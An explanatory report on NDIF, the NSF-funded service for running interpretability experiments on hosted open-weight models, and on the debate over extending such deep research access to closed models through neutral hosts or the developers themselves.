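# Extending the National Deep Inference Fabric from open-weight to proprietary models

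## What the National Deep Inference Fabric is and how it is used

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is an online service for experiments on the internals of large AI models. A team at Northeastern University in Boston develops it with funding from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The models run on computers at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. Researchers write an experiment on their own machine and send it to the service, which runs it inside a model that is already in memory and returns the measurements they requested. NDIF hosts only models that the public can download. Since 2024, its founders have urged commercial developers to adopt the same design for models they keep secret, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

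### Weights, activations and gradients

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which mixes and rescales them. The last layer produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and a high-scoring token becomes the next token in the reply. The computation from input to scores is called a forward pass.

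A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learned in training. They stay the same from prompt to prompt, and anyone who has them and the architecture can run the model. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion weights. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes while it processes a particular input, so they differ with every prompt. They are discarded after the pass unless someone stores them. Researchers often call a single position in a list of activations a neuron.

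The gradient ∂*s*/∂*h* is the rate at which the score *s* of an output token changes with an activation *h*. A small change δ in *h* changes *s* by roughly δ × ∂*s*/∂*h*, so if the gradient is 2, raising the activation by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. Weights have gradients too. Computing either kind of gradient takes a second pass through the network, from the output back towards the input.

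Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. They have to read activations and often change them during a run, which is called an intervention. *OrigaMI* (2026), a paper on software for serving models, describes an intervention in which a program compares an activation at one layer with a stored pattern. If the two match, the program adds a "refusal" vector (a list of numbers that pushes the model towards declining) at a later layer of the same forward pass. The program has to run inside the forward pass, and no rewording of the prompt can achieve the same effect.

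A researcher with enough hardware can do all of this on an open-weight model because its developer publishes the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers an interface that takes and returns text. An outsider can still vary the prompt and record how the replies change, which is a good way to study behaviour. But quite different internal computations can produce the same reply, and the outsider cannot switch off a component to see whether the reply depended on it.

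David Bau, the Northeastern computer scientist who directs NDIF, said in Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* that commercial services don't expose intermediate computations because doing so would be less efficient. Firms may also withhold them to protect their weights for business or safety reasons. Bau compared NDIF to running an AI "with its head stuck in an MRI machine", except that this scanner records every neuron at every moment.

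Anyone can inspect the parameters of an open-weight model, but large models are expensive to run. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the system, reports that a model of 530 billion parameters takes up a terabyte of GPU memory just to load, spread over many devices on several machines. It also surveys 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing gets 25%. In 2019–2020 the median publicly released model was 2.7 times the size of the median model under study; by 2024 the ratio was 10.3. The sample comes from the citations of a single review and stops in 2024, so it describes the situation NDIF was built to fix but not necessarily the present one. Expense only partly explains the use of small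 models, which are also easier to analyse and are sufficient for many questions.

### The service and its users

NDIF has three parts: the computers with the models on them, a programming library, and a training programme.

Researchers write their experiments with the nnsight library. It extends PyTorch, the standard open-source toolkit for neural networks, so most people in the field already know the notation. Older libraries such as TransformerLens and pyvene can also read and change activations, but *eDIF* (2025), a paper on a European counterpart to NDIF, points out that researchers who use them have to host the model themselves. People who don't write code can run experiments on NDIF's models through Workbench, a web application.

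To train people, the project holds workshops for undergraduate and graduate students and works with the Public Interest Technology University Network, a consortium of 63 universities and colleges. According to Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*, the idea is that attendees then act as local experts at their own institutions.

Bau runs the project with four Northeastern colleagues, Jonathan Bell, Carla Brodley, Arjun Guha and Byron Wallace, and NDIF lists an outside advisory board of eleven. NSF announced the founding $9 million grant in 2024. The founding announcements and NSF's 2026 *NAIRR at 2 years* name NCSA's DeltaAI cluster as the hardware, but NDIF's own pages now name Delta, another NCSA system.

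Anyone may install nnsight and run it on their own machines, but NDIF's *The Fabric* limits use of NDIF's computers to educational and research users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Access is free, and a new user needs only an account and an API key, a personal code sent with each request.

The project's home page, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*, lists four language models: Llama 3.1 in its 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions, and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1. It labels the two smallest "hot" and the two largest "warm", which presumably means that the hot models are already in memory and the warm ones can be loaded after a wait. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* features OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and an image generator, FLUX.1-Schnell. The page also offers to deploy models on demand, including checkpoints, which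 are snapshots of a model partway through training. The selection changes, and NDIF's *Get Started* directs users to a status page for the current list. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so the four models on the home page were about two years old by the end of 2026.

Researchers have used the service to study how models encode concepts across languages, track what others believe, and process sentences, according to *NDIF*, an abstract the team wrote for neuroscientists.

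### One experiment from laptop to model and back

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues illustrate the system with an intervention on Llama-3.1-8B. They give the model the prompt "The truth is the" and set three neurons in one layer to a high value. The model then continues with "lie" instead of "truth".

nnsight, running on the researcher's own computer, first downloads a skeleton of the model from Hugging Face, the website where developers publish open models. The skeleton gives the name, shape and number format of every part but contains no weights. Some developers make people ask permission before downloading, and NDIF relies on that permission check to control who may use which model.

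Next the researcher chooses which values inside the model to change. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each contains a block, the MLP, that expands a token's list of 4,096 numbers to 14,336 and then compresses it again. In this example, the researcher works on layer 16, counting from zero, and sets values 394, 5490 and 8929 to 10 at the input to the compressing step, for the last token of the prompt only. In nnsight this takes one line, `mlp.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10`. A second line calls `.save()` on the model's output. Both lines sit inside a code block that opens with `lm.trace(prompt, remote=True)`. Without `remote=True`, the same experiment would run on the researcher's own hardware.

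At this point nothing has run. In the system the paper describes, nnsight records the operations in the block as an intervention graph: a list of operations and the connections between them. Formally, the model's own computation is a graph *C* = (*V*, *A*, *E*), where *V* holds the values, *A* the operations, and *E* the edges that link them. An intervention adds a small second graph, *C*′ = (*V*′, *A*′, *E*′), and two sets of connecting edges:

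- getters, *G* ⊆ *V* × *A*′, which carry a value out of the model and into the researcher's operations;
- setters, *S* ⊆ *V*′ × *A*, which carry a result back into the model.

In the example, a getter fetches the 14,336 values, the researcher's operation overwrites three of them, and a setter passes the altered list to the compressing step. The combined graph cannot contain loops, so an edit cannot depend on a value that the edit itself affects. nnsight can also do a dry run on placeholder data to catch mistakes such as mismatched shapes before the laptop sends anything.

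When the block ends, nnsight converts the graph to JSON, a text format for data, and sends it to NDIF's web server. The request waits in a queue until a router passes it to the machines that run Llama-3.1-8B. Large models such as Llama 3.1 405B do not fit on one GPU, so NDIF splits them into shards. The first shard receives the request and copies it to the others, and all of them wait for the complete graph before they start.

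The forward pass then runs normally until layer 16, where a hook (a piece of code attached to that point) executes the researcher's operations. Every later layer computes on the altered values. The weights do not change, and nnsight removes its hooks after the run, so the next user gets the original model. Several users' experiments can therefore share one loaded copy of a model, an arrangement called co-tenancy.

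The server deletes each intermediate value once no later step uses it, except for values marked with `.save()`. It puts those in a store on the web server, and the laptop downloads them after receiving a message that the run has finished. Here the download includes a score for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary, at every position in the prompt. The last lines of the script run on the laptop, where they find the token with the highest score at the final position and convert it to a word. The researcher could have found that token on the server instead and downloaded only a single number. The researcher therefore decides how much data leaves the host, which matters little when anyone can download the model's weights.

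The example says little about Llama because it covers only one prompt and three neurons, with no account of how the neurons were found. The paper uses it to compare nnsight's notation with ordinary PyTorch. The same intervention takes three lines in nnsight and six in PyTorch. PyPI's *nnsight*, the download page for version 0.8.4 of November 2026, still includes the trace block, `.save()` and `remote=True`, though the library now runs the researcher's Python alongside the model instead of compiling a graph first.

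Besides setting neurons by hand, a researcher can use the same few commands to get the gradient of an output score with respect to any activation, change gradients as they pass back through the network, or train new components on the server. One of the paper's examples trains a probe, a small model that predicts one layer's activations from another's, inside Llama 3.1 405B. Another trains an adapter, a small set of added weights that alters the model's behaviour. For jobs like these, nnsight bundles many forward passes into one session so that data doesn't have to travel back and forth between passes.

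Activation patching, probably the most familiar method, copies an activation from one run into another. The paper's example uses two prompts, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". The researcher replaces the layer 5 activation at the last token of "Louvre" with the one at the last token of "Colosseum". The model's prediction for the Louvre prompt then changes from "Paris" to "Rome", which is evidence that the activation at that layer and token encodes the landmark's identity.

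### How fast the earlier system was

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed the service using activation patching. They measured the graph-based system, before the way nnsight runs code changed, so their results are a guide to the trade-offs but not to today's response times.

The main test compared NDIF with the usual approach, in which researchers load the model on their own high-performance machine, in this case a node with four H100 GPUs. The team tested eight sizes of Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The task used a batch of 32 sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people received something. Over 128 trials, the team timed both the model's setup and the patching. The table gives the average times in seconds for six of the eight sizes, and each total is the sum of the two averages.

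| OPT model | Loading, own node | Loading, NDIF | Patching, own node | Patching, NDIF | Total, own node | Total, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 350 million | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.24 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 1.31 | 1.04 |
| 2.7 billion | 1.87 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 1.99 | 0.85 |
| 13 billion | 5.97 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 6.40 | 1.14 |
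| 66 billion | 23.70 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 | 25.59 | 3.16 |

The paper reports that remote execution improves runtime from about 3 billion parameters upward, but its own figures don't quite support that. Patching alone was slower on NDIF at every model size, by about 0.3 to 0.85 seconds, mostly because of the time needed to send the request and fetch the result. When loading time is included, NDIF is already faster at 1.3 billion parameters. The whole gain comes from skipping the loading step, because NDIF's copy of the model was already in memory when timing began. Llama 3.1 70B likewise took 43.6 seconds to load on the researchers' own node and 0.7 seconds to reach through NDIF.

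Someone who has the hardware loads the model once and then runs many experiments. For a 66-billion-parameter model, NDIF saves 23 seconds of loading time, but it runs each batch more slowly, so the private node is faster overall after about 28 batches. NDIF would also lose its advantage if it had to load the model on request. Speed is therefore a fairly weak reason to use the service. A much better reason is that most academic groups do not have a node with four H100s.

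The team also compared NDIF with Petals, in which volunteers each host some of a model's layers and pass activations to one another over the internet. To intervene on a model in Petals, researchers download the activations, edit them on their own computer, and send them back. The team set up private copies of both systems on one server with a single GPU and a network connection of about 60 megabytes per second. The two performed about equally on plain inference, but NDIF was significantly faster at activation patching because it edited the activations and computed the final metric on the server, then returned only the metric. A faster network would presumably narrow the gap, but an interpretability experiment can involve far more data than its result does, and running the code on the server avoids transferring that data.

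In the last test, the team simulated between 1 and 100 users simultaneously asking Llama-3.1-8B, on a single GPU, for the output of a random layer. The median wait grew roughly in proportion to the number of users, and waits became less predictable, as one would expect from a system that handled requests in turn, with a separate forward pass for each. The developers planned to merge several users' requests into one pass, which would shorten waits but would also mean running different users' experiments in the same computation.

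## The case for hosting closed models on a neutral research service

The NDIF team built its service for open-weight models, but its director was already thinking about closed ones before the service opened. In *The Right Kind of Openness for AI*, Bau (2024) called the choice between open and closed AI a false dichotomy. He thought companies that keep their models closed were right to worry about misuse and stolen weights, but wrong to imply that a sealed service is the only remedy. He agreed with advocates of open release about the benefits of transparency, but said they assume those benefits will follow once the weights are public. He called for a "middle path", which three later texts described in more detail: a memo of July 2024, the discussion section of the paper that introduced NDIF, and a submission to the US government in March 2025.

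### The argument

*Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) begins by criticizing both closed and open models. Independent researchers cannot examine the internals of closed models, so a few companies hold most of the knowledge about the largest systems, and everyone else is badly placed to explain or fix a new kind of problem. With open models, the developer cannot recall the weights once people have copied them. Bau's example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights Stability AI published. People used it to make deepfake pornography and child sexual abuse material, and the company had no practical way to stop them.

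The third premise is that a hosted interface can give researchers access to a model's computation without giving them the weights. They could do with a closed model what they now do with open ones on NDIF, including fine-tuning (training the model further on their own data). Bau takes the general idea from Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, which proposed giving outside researchers the minimum access their work requires. NDIF's interface goes well beyond that minimum and exposes nearly everything short of the weights, on the theory that nobody knows in advance which measurement will matter.

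If all three premises hold, outsiders can study a model in depth and the developer can still withdraw it. A host can switch off a dangerous model or replace a faulty version for every user at once.

The first premise is right about research on model internals but too strong for scrutiny in general. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, sort research goals by whether a closed model can support them. They consider a closed model good enough to prove that some behaviour is possible. For evaluating or comparing models, they consider it adequate only in principle, because the developer can change or retire a version and because the product adds hidden prompts, filters and other software around the model. They conclude that a closed model cannot support research on internal mechanisms.

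Besides giving access to a model's internals, a research host could run the bare model and keep the version fixed. But two of Bau's aims conflict here. His memo lists automatic model updates among the safety advantages of a shared service, but an update in the middle of a study stops another team from repeating it. The host would have to keep the old version, with its known fault, available to researchers.

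The second premise is sound, but it is only a reason not to publish the weights of a dangerous model. An ordinary text-only service would withhold them just as well as NDIF would. For models already in circulation, it is too late to withhold the weights.

Bau argues that outsiders need to see a model's internals, even if the developer's own staff can, because nobody can test for a problem they haven't thought of. In *Resilience and Interpretability*, a talk from the same month as the memo, Bau (2024) described a day and night in a Zurich hotel after a faulty CrowdStrike software update had disabled computers around the world. The staff could still check guests in, using a master key and paper spreadsheets, because they understood what the broken system did, had another way of doing it and had permission to use it. They could do nothing about the lights and heating, which malfunctioned all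 night. Bau argues that people who depend on AI likewise need understanding, control and the authority to act, and that evaluations designed around known risks provide none of these when something new goes wrong.

This is a fairly good argument for spreading knowledge of AI internals beyond a few firms, but a weaker one that access would have caught any particular failure. The main success described in the talk is an edit to an image generator that had drawn doctors as men. That fault was already known, and Bau's lab could change the model's weights directly.

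### The comparison with the web

Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) made the proposal to the US government in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, a response to a call for comments on the White House AI Action Plan. Bau's co-authors were Tom McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire, Sarah Schwettmann of the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They argue from national competitiveness rather than from resilience, as the memo did, and complain that research on reasoning models had shifted to China's DeepSeek R1.

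Its main comparison is with the early internet. Around 2000, AOL controlled internet access for millions of people and had a market value of $350 billion. Bau and colleagues argue that AOL declined because it focused on controlling access, while Google, Amazon and Meta prospered by making the open web useful and understandable. They think developers of closed models are repeating AOL's mistake.

The web is also comparable on a technical level, because a site's server code stays secret while anyone can read the code that reaches the browser. Third parties can therefore analyse and organise what the web contains without seeing how each site works internally. The developer of an open-weight model similarly keeps the training details private but publishes everything needed to run the model. Bau and colleagues want to keep both the training details and the weights secret, while letting outsiders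 examine and alter the calculations the model performs on a given input. They call this "open-inference AI".

The analogy illustrates partial secrecy, but the two cases differ in who possesses the visible part. Browser code arrives on the user's computer, where the user can keep and study it without asking permission. On NDIF, the calculation stays on the host's machines, and researchers receive only what the host lets them download. The submission's diagram pairs the open web with open-weight models because both permit copying. The web's early innovators benefited from this ability to copy, which the proposal removes.

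Bau and colleagues promise "permissionless innovation" along with monitoring and download limits, but a researcher who needs an account that the host can close still depends on the host's permission. They partly recognise this problem, adding that researchers and entrepreneurs would need enough secure computing power and a stable, neutral set of access rules. They also ask for a working group at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a common technical standard, so that a tool built for one company's model would work on another's. These rules and resources would have to give researchers the freedom that people on the web get from having their own copy, and Bau and colleagues leave their design open.

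### Who would hold the weights

The three texts variously describe hosting a closed model on the NSF-funded service, with another trusted provider, or with its own developer, who would run NDIF's software. Bau and his co-authors don't compare these arrangements side by side, so the last two columns of the table are partly inferred from how NDIF works today.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who admits researchers | Who can see their work |
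|---|---|---|---|
| NSF-funded service | NDIF, on NCSA's computers | NDIF, with the developer's consent for its own model | Staff at NDIF and NCSA |
| Another trusted provider | The provider | The provider, on terms agreed with the developer | The provider's staff |
| Developer runs NDIF's software | The developer | The developer | The developer's staff |

Bau describes the benefit as letting researchers work "without taking custody" of the model, which is true in all three cases. But if NDIF or another provider runs the model, that organisation takes custody, and the developer has to trust its security as well as its researchers. The weights stay inside the company only if the developer runs the software itself.

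The memo gives little support for putting closed models on the NSF-funded service. Bau writes that the service will "initially" be a neutral host, but he defines its mission under NSF as research on large open models and calls it a pilot for later commercial or regulatory deployments. The most natural reading is that NDIF would demonstrate the method on open models and leave closed ones to others. The current access rules support this reading because they limit NDIF's computers to research and education users with a US connection. A company that wanted to build a product on a closed model could not use them.

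In the longer term, Bau imagines a federation, or "fabric", of several providers that share one interface. Some would offer technical protection against theft of closed weights, such as limits on how much data users can download. Others would be disinterested third parties whom both model developers and their customers trust. He does not require any one provider to be both secure and neutral, but the host of a secret model would need to be, and few candidates are. A developer could guard its own weights very well and still not be neutral. A university could be neutral, but it might not be able to stop a determined thief. Some large cloud companies have the security, but Google, for one, also develops models that compete with those it might host.

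Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest the simplest arrangement when they encourage commercial providers to adopt the approach "as part of their products". The 2025 submission is also consistent with this arrangement, since it emphasizes that developers keep control of their weights and monitor use. The weights stay where they are, and no new institution is needed. The drawback is that researchers would send their experiments to the company they are studying. The company could turn away a critic, see which hypotheses a team was testing, or end a project that was going badly for it. The design of the software does not prevent this, though contracts or regulation might.

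The case for a neutral host therefore needs a fourth premise, that developers should not control research on their own models. Bau offers a version of this premise in a footnote on commercial grounds, because firms that customise models do not want to reveal their work to a competitor.

### What developers and their customers might gain

Bau's talk divides a large AI product into two parts. Training the underlying model takes about $100 million of electricity, by his rough figure, while adapting it to a particular purpose costs about $1,000. The same companies currently control both parts, so the high cost of training also limits competition in adaptation. If outsiders could inspect and adapt a closed model in depth, many more of them could afford to compete in adapting it.

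According to the memo, neutral hosting would also benefit model developers. Firms that build applications would invest more in a closed model if they could understand and control it better, and the model's developer would benefit from what they built. Suppose an insurance software company wants to adapt a closed model using ten years of annotated claims. Sending the claims to the model's developer would show a potential rival which data the company has and which methods work. A host that sells neither models nor insurance software would have much less reason to exploit that knowledge.

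Bau cites no survey of such firms and doesn't estimate what they would spend. The evidence is better for a similar reluctance among organisations that write safety tests. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* that evaluators want to keep unpublished test questions away from developers, because a model that has trained on the questions will get inflated scores. Developers don't want to give evaluators the weights. Both sides would accept a third party's site for running the tests, although an evaluator's questions are a much smaller asset than a company's whole business.

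It is less clear whether developers would benefit overall. By Bau's own account, the bundle is valuable to them, and a neutral host would help other firms take the customisation business. The developer would gain only if market growth outweighed its loss of share. A service restricted to research would not bring in the paying customers, and would give the developer mostly findings about its model, some of them unwelcome. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also caution that such transparency could help people exploit a model's vulnerabilities. The developer's live product would be exposed to that risk.

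### Whether the system is ready for secret weights

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues name the lack of access to models such as GPT-4 and Claude as a key limitation of their work. They say they designed the system with developers' need for secrecy in mind, and that it is "technically feasible for companies" to support it on those terms, but they report tests only on open models. The 2025 submission goes further, describing NDIF as already "preventing exfiltration", the theft of weights through the service. But NDIF hosted only weights that anyone could download from Hugging Face, so nobody had a reason to steal them, and the absence of thefts is not evidence of security.

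Getting hold of the software is certainly feasible. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, lists the NDIF server under the MIT licence, which lets a company run and modify it for free. Making it safe for a closed model would take further work, some of it visible in the system that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe:

- The skeleton that nnsight downloads would hand researchers an architecture the developer may want to keep secret.
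- Users work with a copy of the parameters, which protects the shared original from alteration. A readable copy is exactly what the developer of a secret model has to prevent.
- A closed model has no public download page, so the host could not rely on Hugging Face's permission check and would need its own way of deciding whom to admit.

None of these obstacles looks insurmountable. A developer could publish a disguised skeleton of the model and block any operation that reads a weight directly. But each change would stop researchers from doing something they can do on NDIF now. The feasibility claim also dates from the graph-based system, and nnsight has since changed how it runs researchers' code.

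The best evidence in favour is Garçon, an internal system Anthropic built so that its researchers could inspect and modify large models on a remote cluster. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite it as one of the two closest precursors to their own system. Garçon shows that a developer can give people remote access to the internals of a proprietary model without sending the weights to their laptops. Its users were employees, though, and it ran whatever code they wrote. That made sharing a model unsafe, so each user needed a separate running copy, which was expensive. NDIF proposes to let outsiders do the same kind of work on one shared copy.

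### Attempts up to December 2026

Nothing published by early December 2026 indicates that a closed model has run on NDIF, or that a developer has offered nnsight to outsiders for research on a closed model, though a private trial could have gone unnoticed.

NDIF lists only open models, and its external advisory board members come from universities and academic computing centres, not from companies that develop closed models. In August 2026, Bau Lab was still promoting the memo and the submission on its web page *Creating Resilience in AI*, which listed no closed-model host. The federation has made more progress with open models, which the European counterpart described in *eDIF* also uses.

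Google provided the closest thing to a protected host for a proprietary model, in a project unconnected with NDIF. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. The weights and questions went into a secure enclave, a computing environment whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unreleased questions about hazards such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own set on harmful content in a local context.

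OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an earlier trial in 2024, in which Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tested the approach with GPT-2, an old public model, and part of a public biology dataset. OpenMined, a nonprofit, makes the software that coordinated both that trial and the 2026 pilot. The pilot went further because both sides used confidential material. It shows that at least one large developer will load proprietary weights into an environment where outsiders can run tests the developer cannot see.

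It still fell short of what Bau proposes. The evaluators could study the model's answers but not its activations or gradients, and the model was small enough to run on a single GPU. The enclave ran in Google's cloud, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Google's services signed and verified the report on which software was running. AVERI also accepted, as a compromise, that some of Google's code would stay closed to inspection. No independent organisation hosted the model, and neutrality depended on encryption and on trust in Google and the chip makers.

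The pilot's procedure would also be awkward for interpretability research. Both parties had to review and approve the code before it ran, and Trask and colleagues now regard legal agreements and code review as a bigger obstacle than computing costs. An evaluator can prepare one test and run it once, but interpretability researchers tend to run an experiment, look at the result and change it, and individual runs on NDIF can last a fraction of a second. Because a host could not put every run through a joint review, it would have to approve a whole class of experiments in advance, which the pilot did not try.

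Trask and colleagues write that some evaluators outside the model teams have received direct access to weights for work such as probing activations, but that this usually takes a deep relationship with the developer, such as being its employee. OpenAI has begun to formalise access for outsiders, and signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the programme fell short of what the company had pledged. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised.

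## The case for keeping weights with their developers

Developers could let outsiders examine closed models much more closely without sending the weights to NDIF or anyone else. The idea goes back to structured access, in which people use a model through an interface that limits what they can do and stops them from copying it. Toby Shevlane described structured access in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), as a way to combine the benefits of releasing a model with those of withholding it.

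NDIF fits that description too, so the disagreement is about who should run the computers. The argument for leaving the weights where they are is that every new site adds people and software that could leak them. Developers already run the models, and they can grant access for a named project and end it when the project ends.

### Why a second site adds risk

Suppose the chance that thieves steal a developer's weights in a given year is *d*, and the chance that they steal a separate host's copy is *h*. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *h*), or about *d* + *h* when both are small. If each is 2%, the total is just under 4%. A host as secure as the developer would nearly double the risk, because the developer has to keep its own copy to serve customers. A host ten times as secure would increase the risk by only about a tenth.

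Nobody has good estimates of *d* or *h*. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the effect of deeper access on model theft as an open research question, and the evidence since then is mostly expert judgement. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, report the work of a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. They consulted 39 experts, some from AI companies, and rated how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of security failure. Access to the computers that run a model got the highest rating for stolen login credentials and for access that continues after it should have ended. An outside host would need that access to run the model. The ratings are judgements rather than counts of incidents, and Google, an interested party, supported the project.

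Their clearest real example is LLaMA, the first of Meta's Llama models. In February 2023 Meta distributed it to researchers it had approved, but the complete weights then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. The leak is strong evidence against sending out files, which NDIF wouldn't do, but weaker evidence against letting a professional host keep the only outside copy and give researchers remote access to it.

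*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) mentions that customers could fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so at least one closed model already ran on another company's service. A developer that has accepted a second site for commercial reasons can hardly object to one on principle. IFP, a Washington think tank, argued in its response to the 2025 call for comments on the AI Action Plan that AI companies underinvest in defences against state-backed hackers because each fears falling behind its rivals. If so, the weights are not very safe at developers' own sites. But a university-based host with less money would probably not do better against the same attackers, so weak security at developers' sites is more a reason to improve those sites than to add new ones.

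An outside host would also need the model's architecture and the code that runs it, which a developer may guard almost as closely as the weights, and would need them again for each new version. The developer already has all of this working. However, Bucknall and Trager point out that a research interface might have to run separately from the commercial one, so that its extra security doesn't slow down ordinary requests. In that case the developer would have to set up a second service too, though on its own premises, and keeping the model there would save less work.

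The argument about tying access to a project is the weakest of these. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, permissions limited to the task, and work environments from which nobody can export data, but a neutral host could provide all of these too. The developer's main advantage is that when an arrangement ends, it can immediately close an account on its own system. A host that has held the weights must delete them, and the developer has to trust that the host has done so.

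### Ways to study a model that stays put

Bucknall and Trager proposed the research interface in 2023, after reviewing published safety research and interviewing twelve AI researchers. They called it a "research API" (an API is a channel through which programs send requests to a service). It would offer more than the commercial version: the model's scores for possible next tokens, more control over how the model picks among them, fine-tuning, continued access to old versions, and families of related models that differ in size or training. Researchers who had earned more trust, perhaps by signing confidentiality agreements, would get access to more sensitive features.

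Bucknall and Trager's list did not include reading or changing weights and activations, so the original research interface would not have supported the experiments that NDIF exists to run. They left these out because they considered internals too sensitive and the methods that used them immature. One of their interviewees thought no interpretability technique was yet practical on the largest models. The second reason is now much weaker, because NDIF's developers have trained a probe inside the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but internals are still sensitive.

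A research interface that exposed activations would look a lot like NDIF, and a developer could simply run NDIF's software. A more cautious option is to have outsiders write the experiment and the developer run it. Bucknall and Trager describe a version of this from OpenMined, in which a researcher develops the code on mock pieces of the model and data, the developer then runs it on the real system, and the researcher receives only the result.

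Bucknall and Trager's interviewees disagreed about whether interpretability research could work that way. One thought it might for causal tracing, a relative of activation patching that locates the parts of a model on which an answer depends. The researcher could receive a map of the important locations without seeing any of the underlying numbers. Another thought that even such a map would reveal the number and size of the model's components. The arrangement would also be slow. If an employee had to check and launch every revision of an experiment, a morning's work on NDIF could take weeks.

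Researchers could avoid some of that delay by visiting the developer and working directly on a company machine. Charnock and colleagues list the usual precautions: screening visitors, escorting them, keeping documents in a review room, and barring outside devices from wireless networks. They cite guidance from financial and medicines regulators as evidence that other industries routinely manage such visits. A visit suits a small team with a defined task and a travel budget. It would do little to help the students NDIF trains in its workshops, and few companies would want dozens of academic groups on site.

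Most of the access that outsiders have received is a package that the developer tailors for a professional evaluator, usually to test for dangerous capabilities before a release.

### What developers offered in 2025 and 2026

Charnock and colleagues surveyed public evaluation reports and sorted access into three levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before it. The examples in the last column come from their paper.

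| Level | What outsiders can do with the model | Examples up to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts before release, read the reasoning text, use versions without refusal training, switch off safety filters | OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon for prompts; OpenAI for reasoning text |
| AL2 | Fine-tune on their own data, change how the model picks tokens, see token probabilities and the filters' responses | OpenAI for fine-tuning and probabilities; OpenAI and Anthropic for filter scores |
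| AL3 | Read and change activations, gradients and raw output scores; fine-tune towards a goal they define; test the filters separately | None |

The main improvement in 2025 was access to reasoning text, the intermediate working a model writes before its answer. It helps an evaluator tell whether a model failed a dangerous task because it couldn't do it or because it declined to try. OpenAI also told METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was useful, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

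Government bodies received the deepest documented access to safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart several versions of their safety filters, along with design details, known vulnerabilities and the filters' scores. Access to models without refusal training is less well documented. Charnock and colleagues place these models in AL1 based on their reading of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and they don't name a developer that supplied such a model.

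Outside evaluators also had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given more than 20. They argue that in three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find only obvious problems because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Interpretability would suffer more than most kinds of testing, because a team that gets a week with an unfamiliar model may spend much of it working out where to look.

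Charnock and colleagues report that no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. No outsider had publicly documented access to such a model's full activations or gradients, or the ability to fine-tune it with a custom loss function (the formula that defines what training rewards). No company appeared to have shared a detailed breakdown of its training data either. They relied on public information and warn that actual practice may differ. Trask and colleagues report that a few evaluators with close ties to a developer have probed activations, so practice evidently does differ in places. Google's double-blind pilot, later in 2026, did not include access to internals.

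These levels suit evaluators better than academics. A researcher who wants to patch a single activation needs AL3. Charnock and colleagues suggest that level when there is a large jump in capability, when a release depends on the results, or when privacy-preserving tools can support it. AL3 also includes internal test reports and details of the training data, which that researcher may not need. Companies may mix levels under the proposal, so a developer could in principle offer access to the internals without this extra information, though none is known to have done so.

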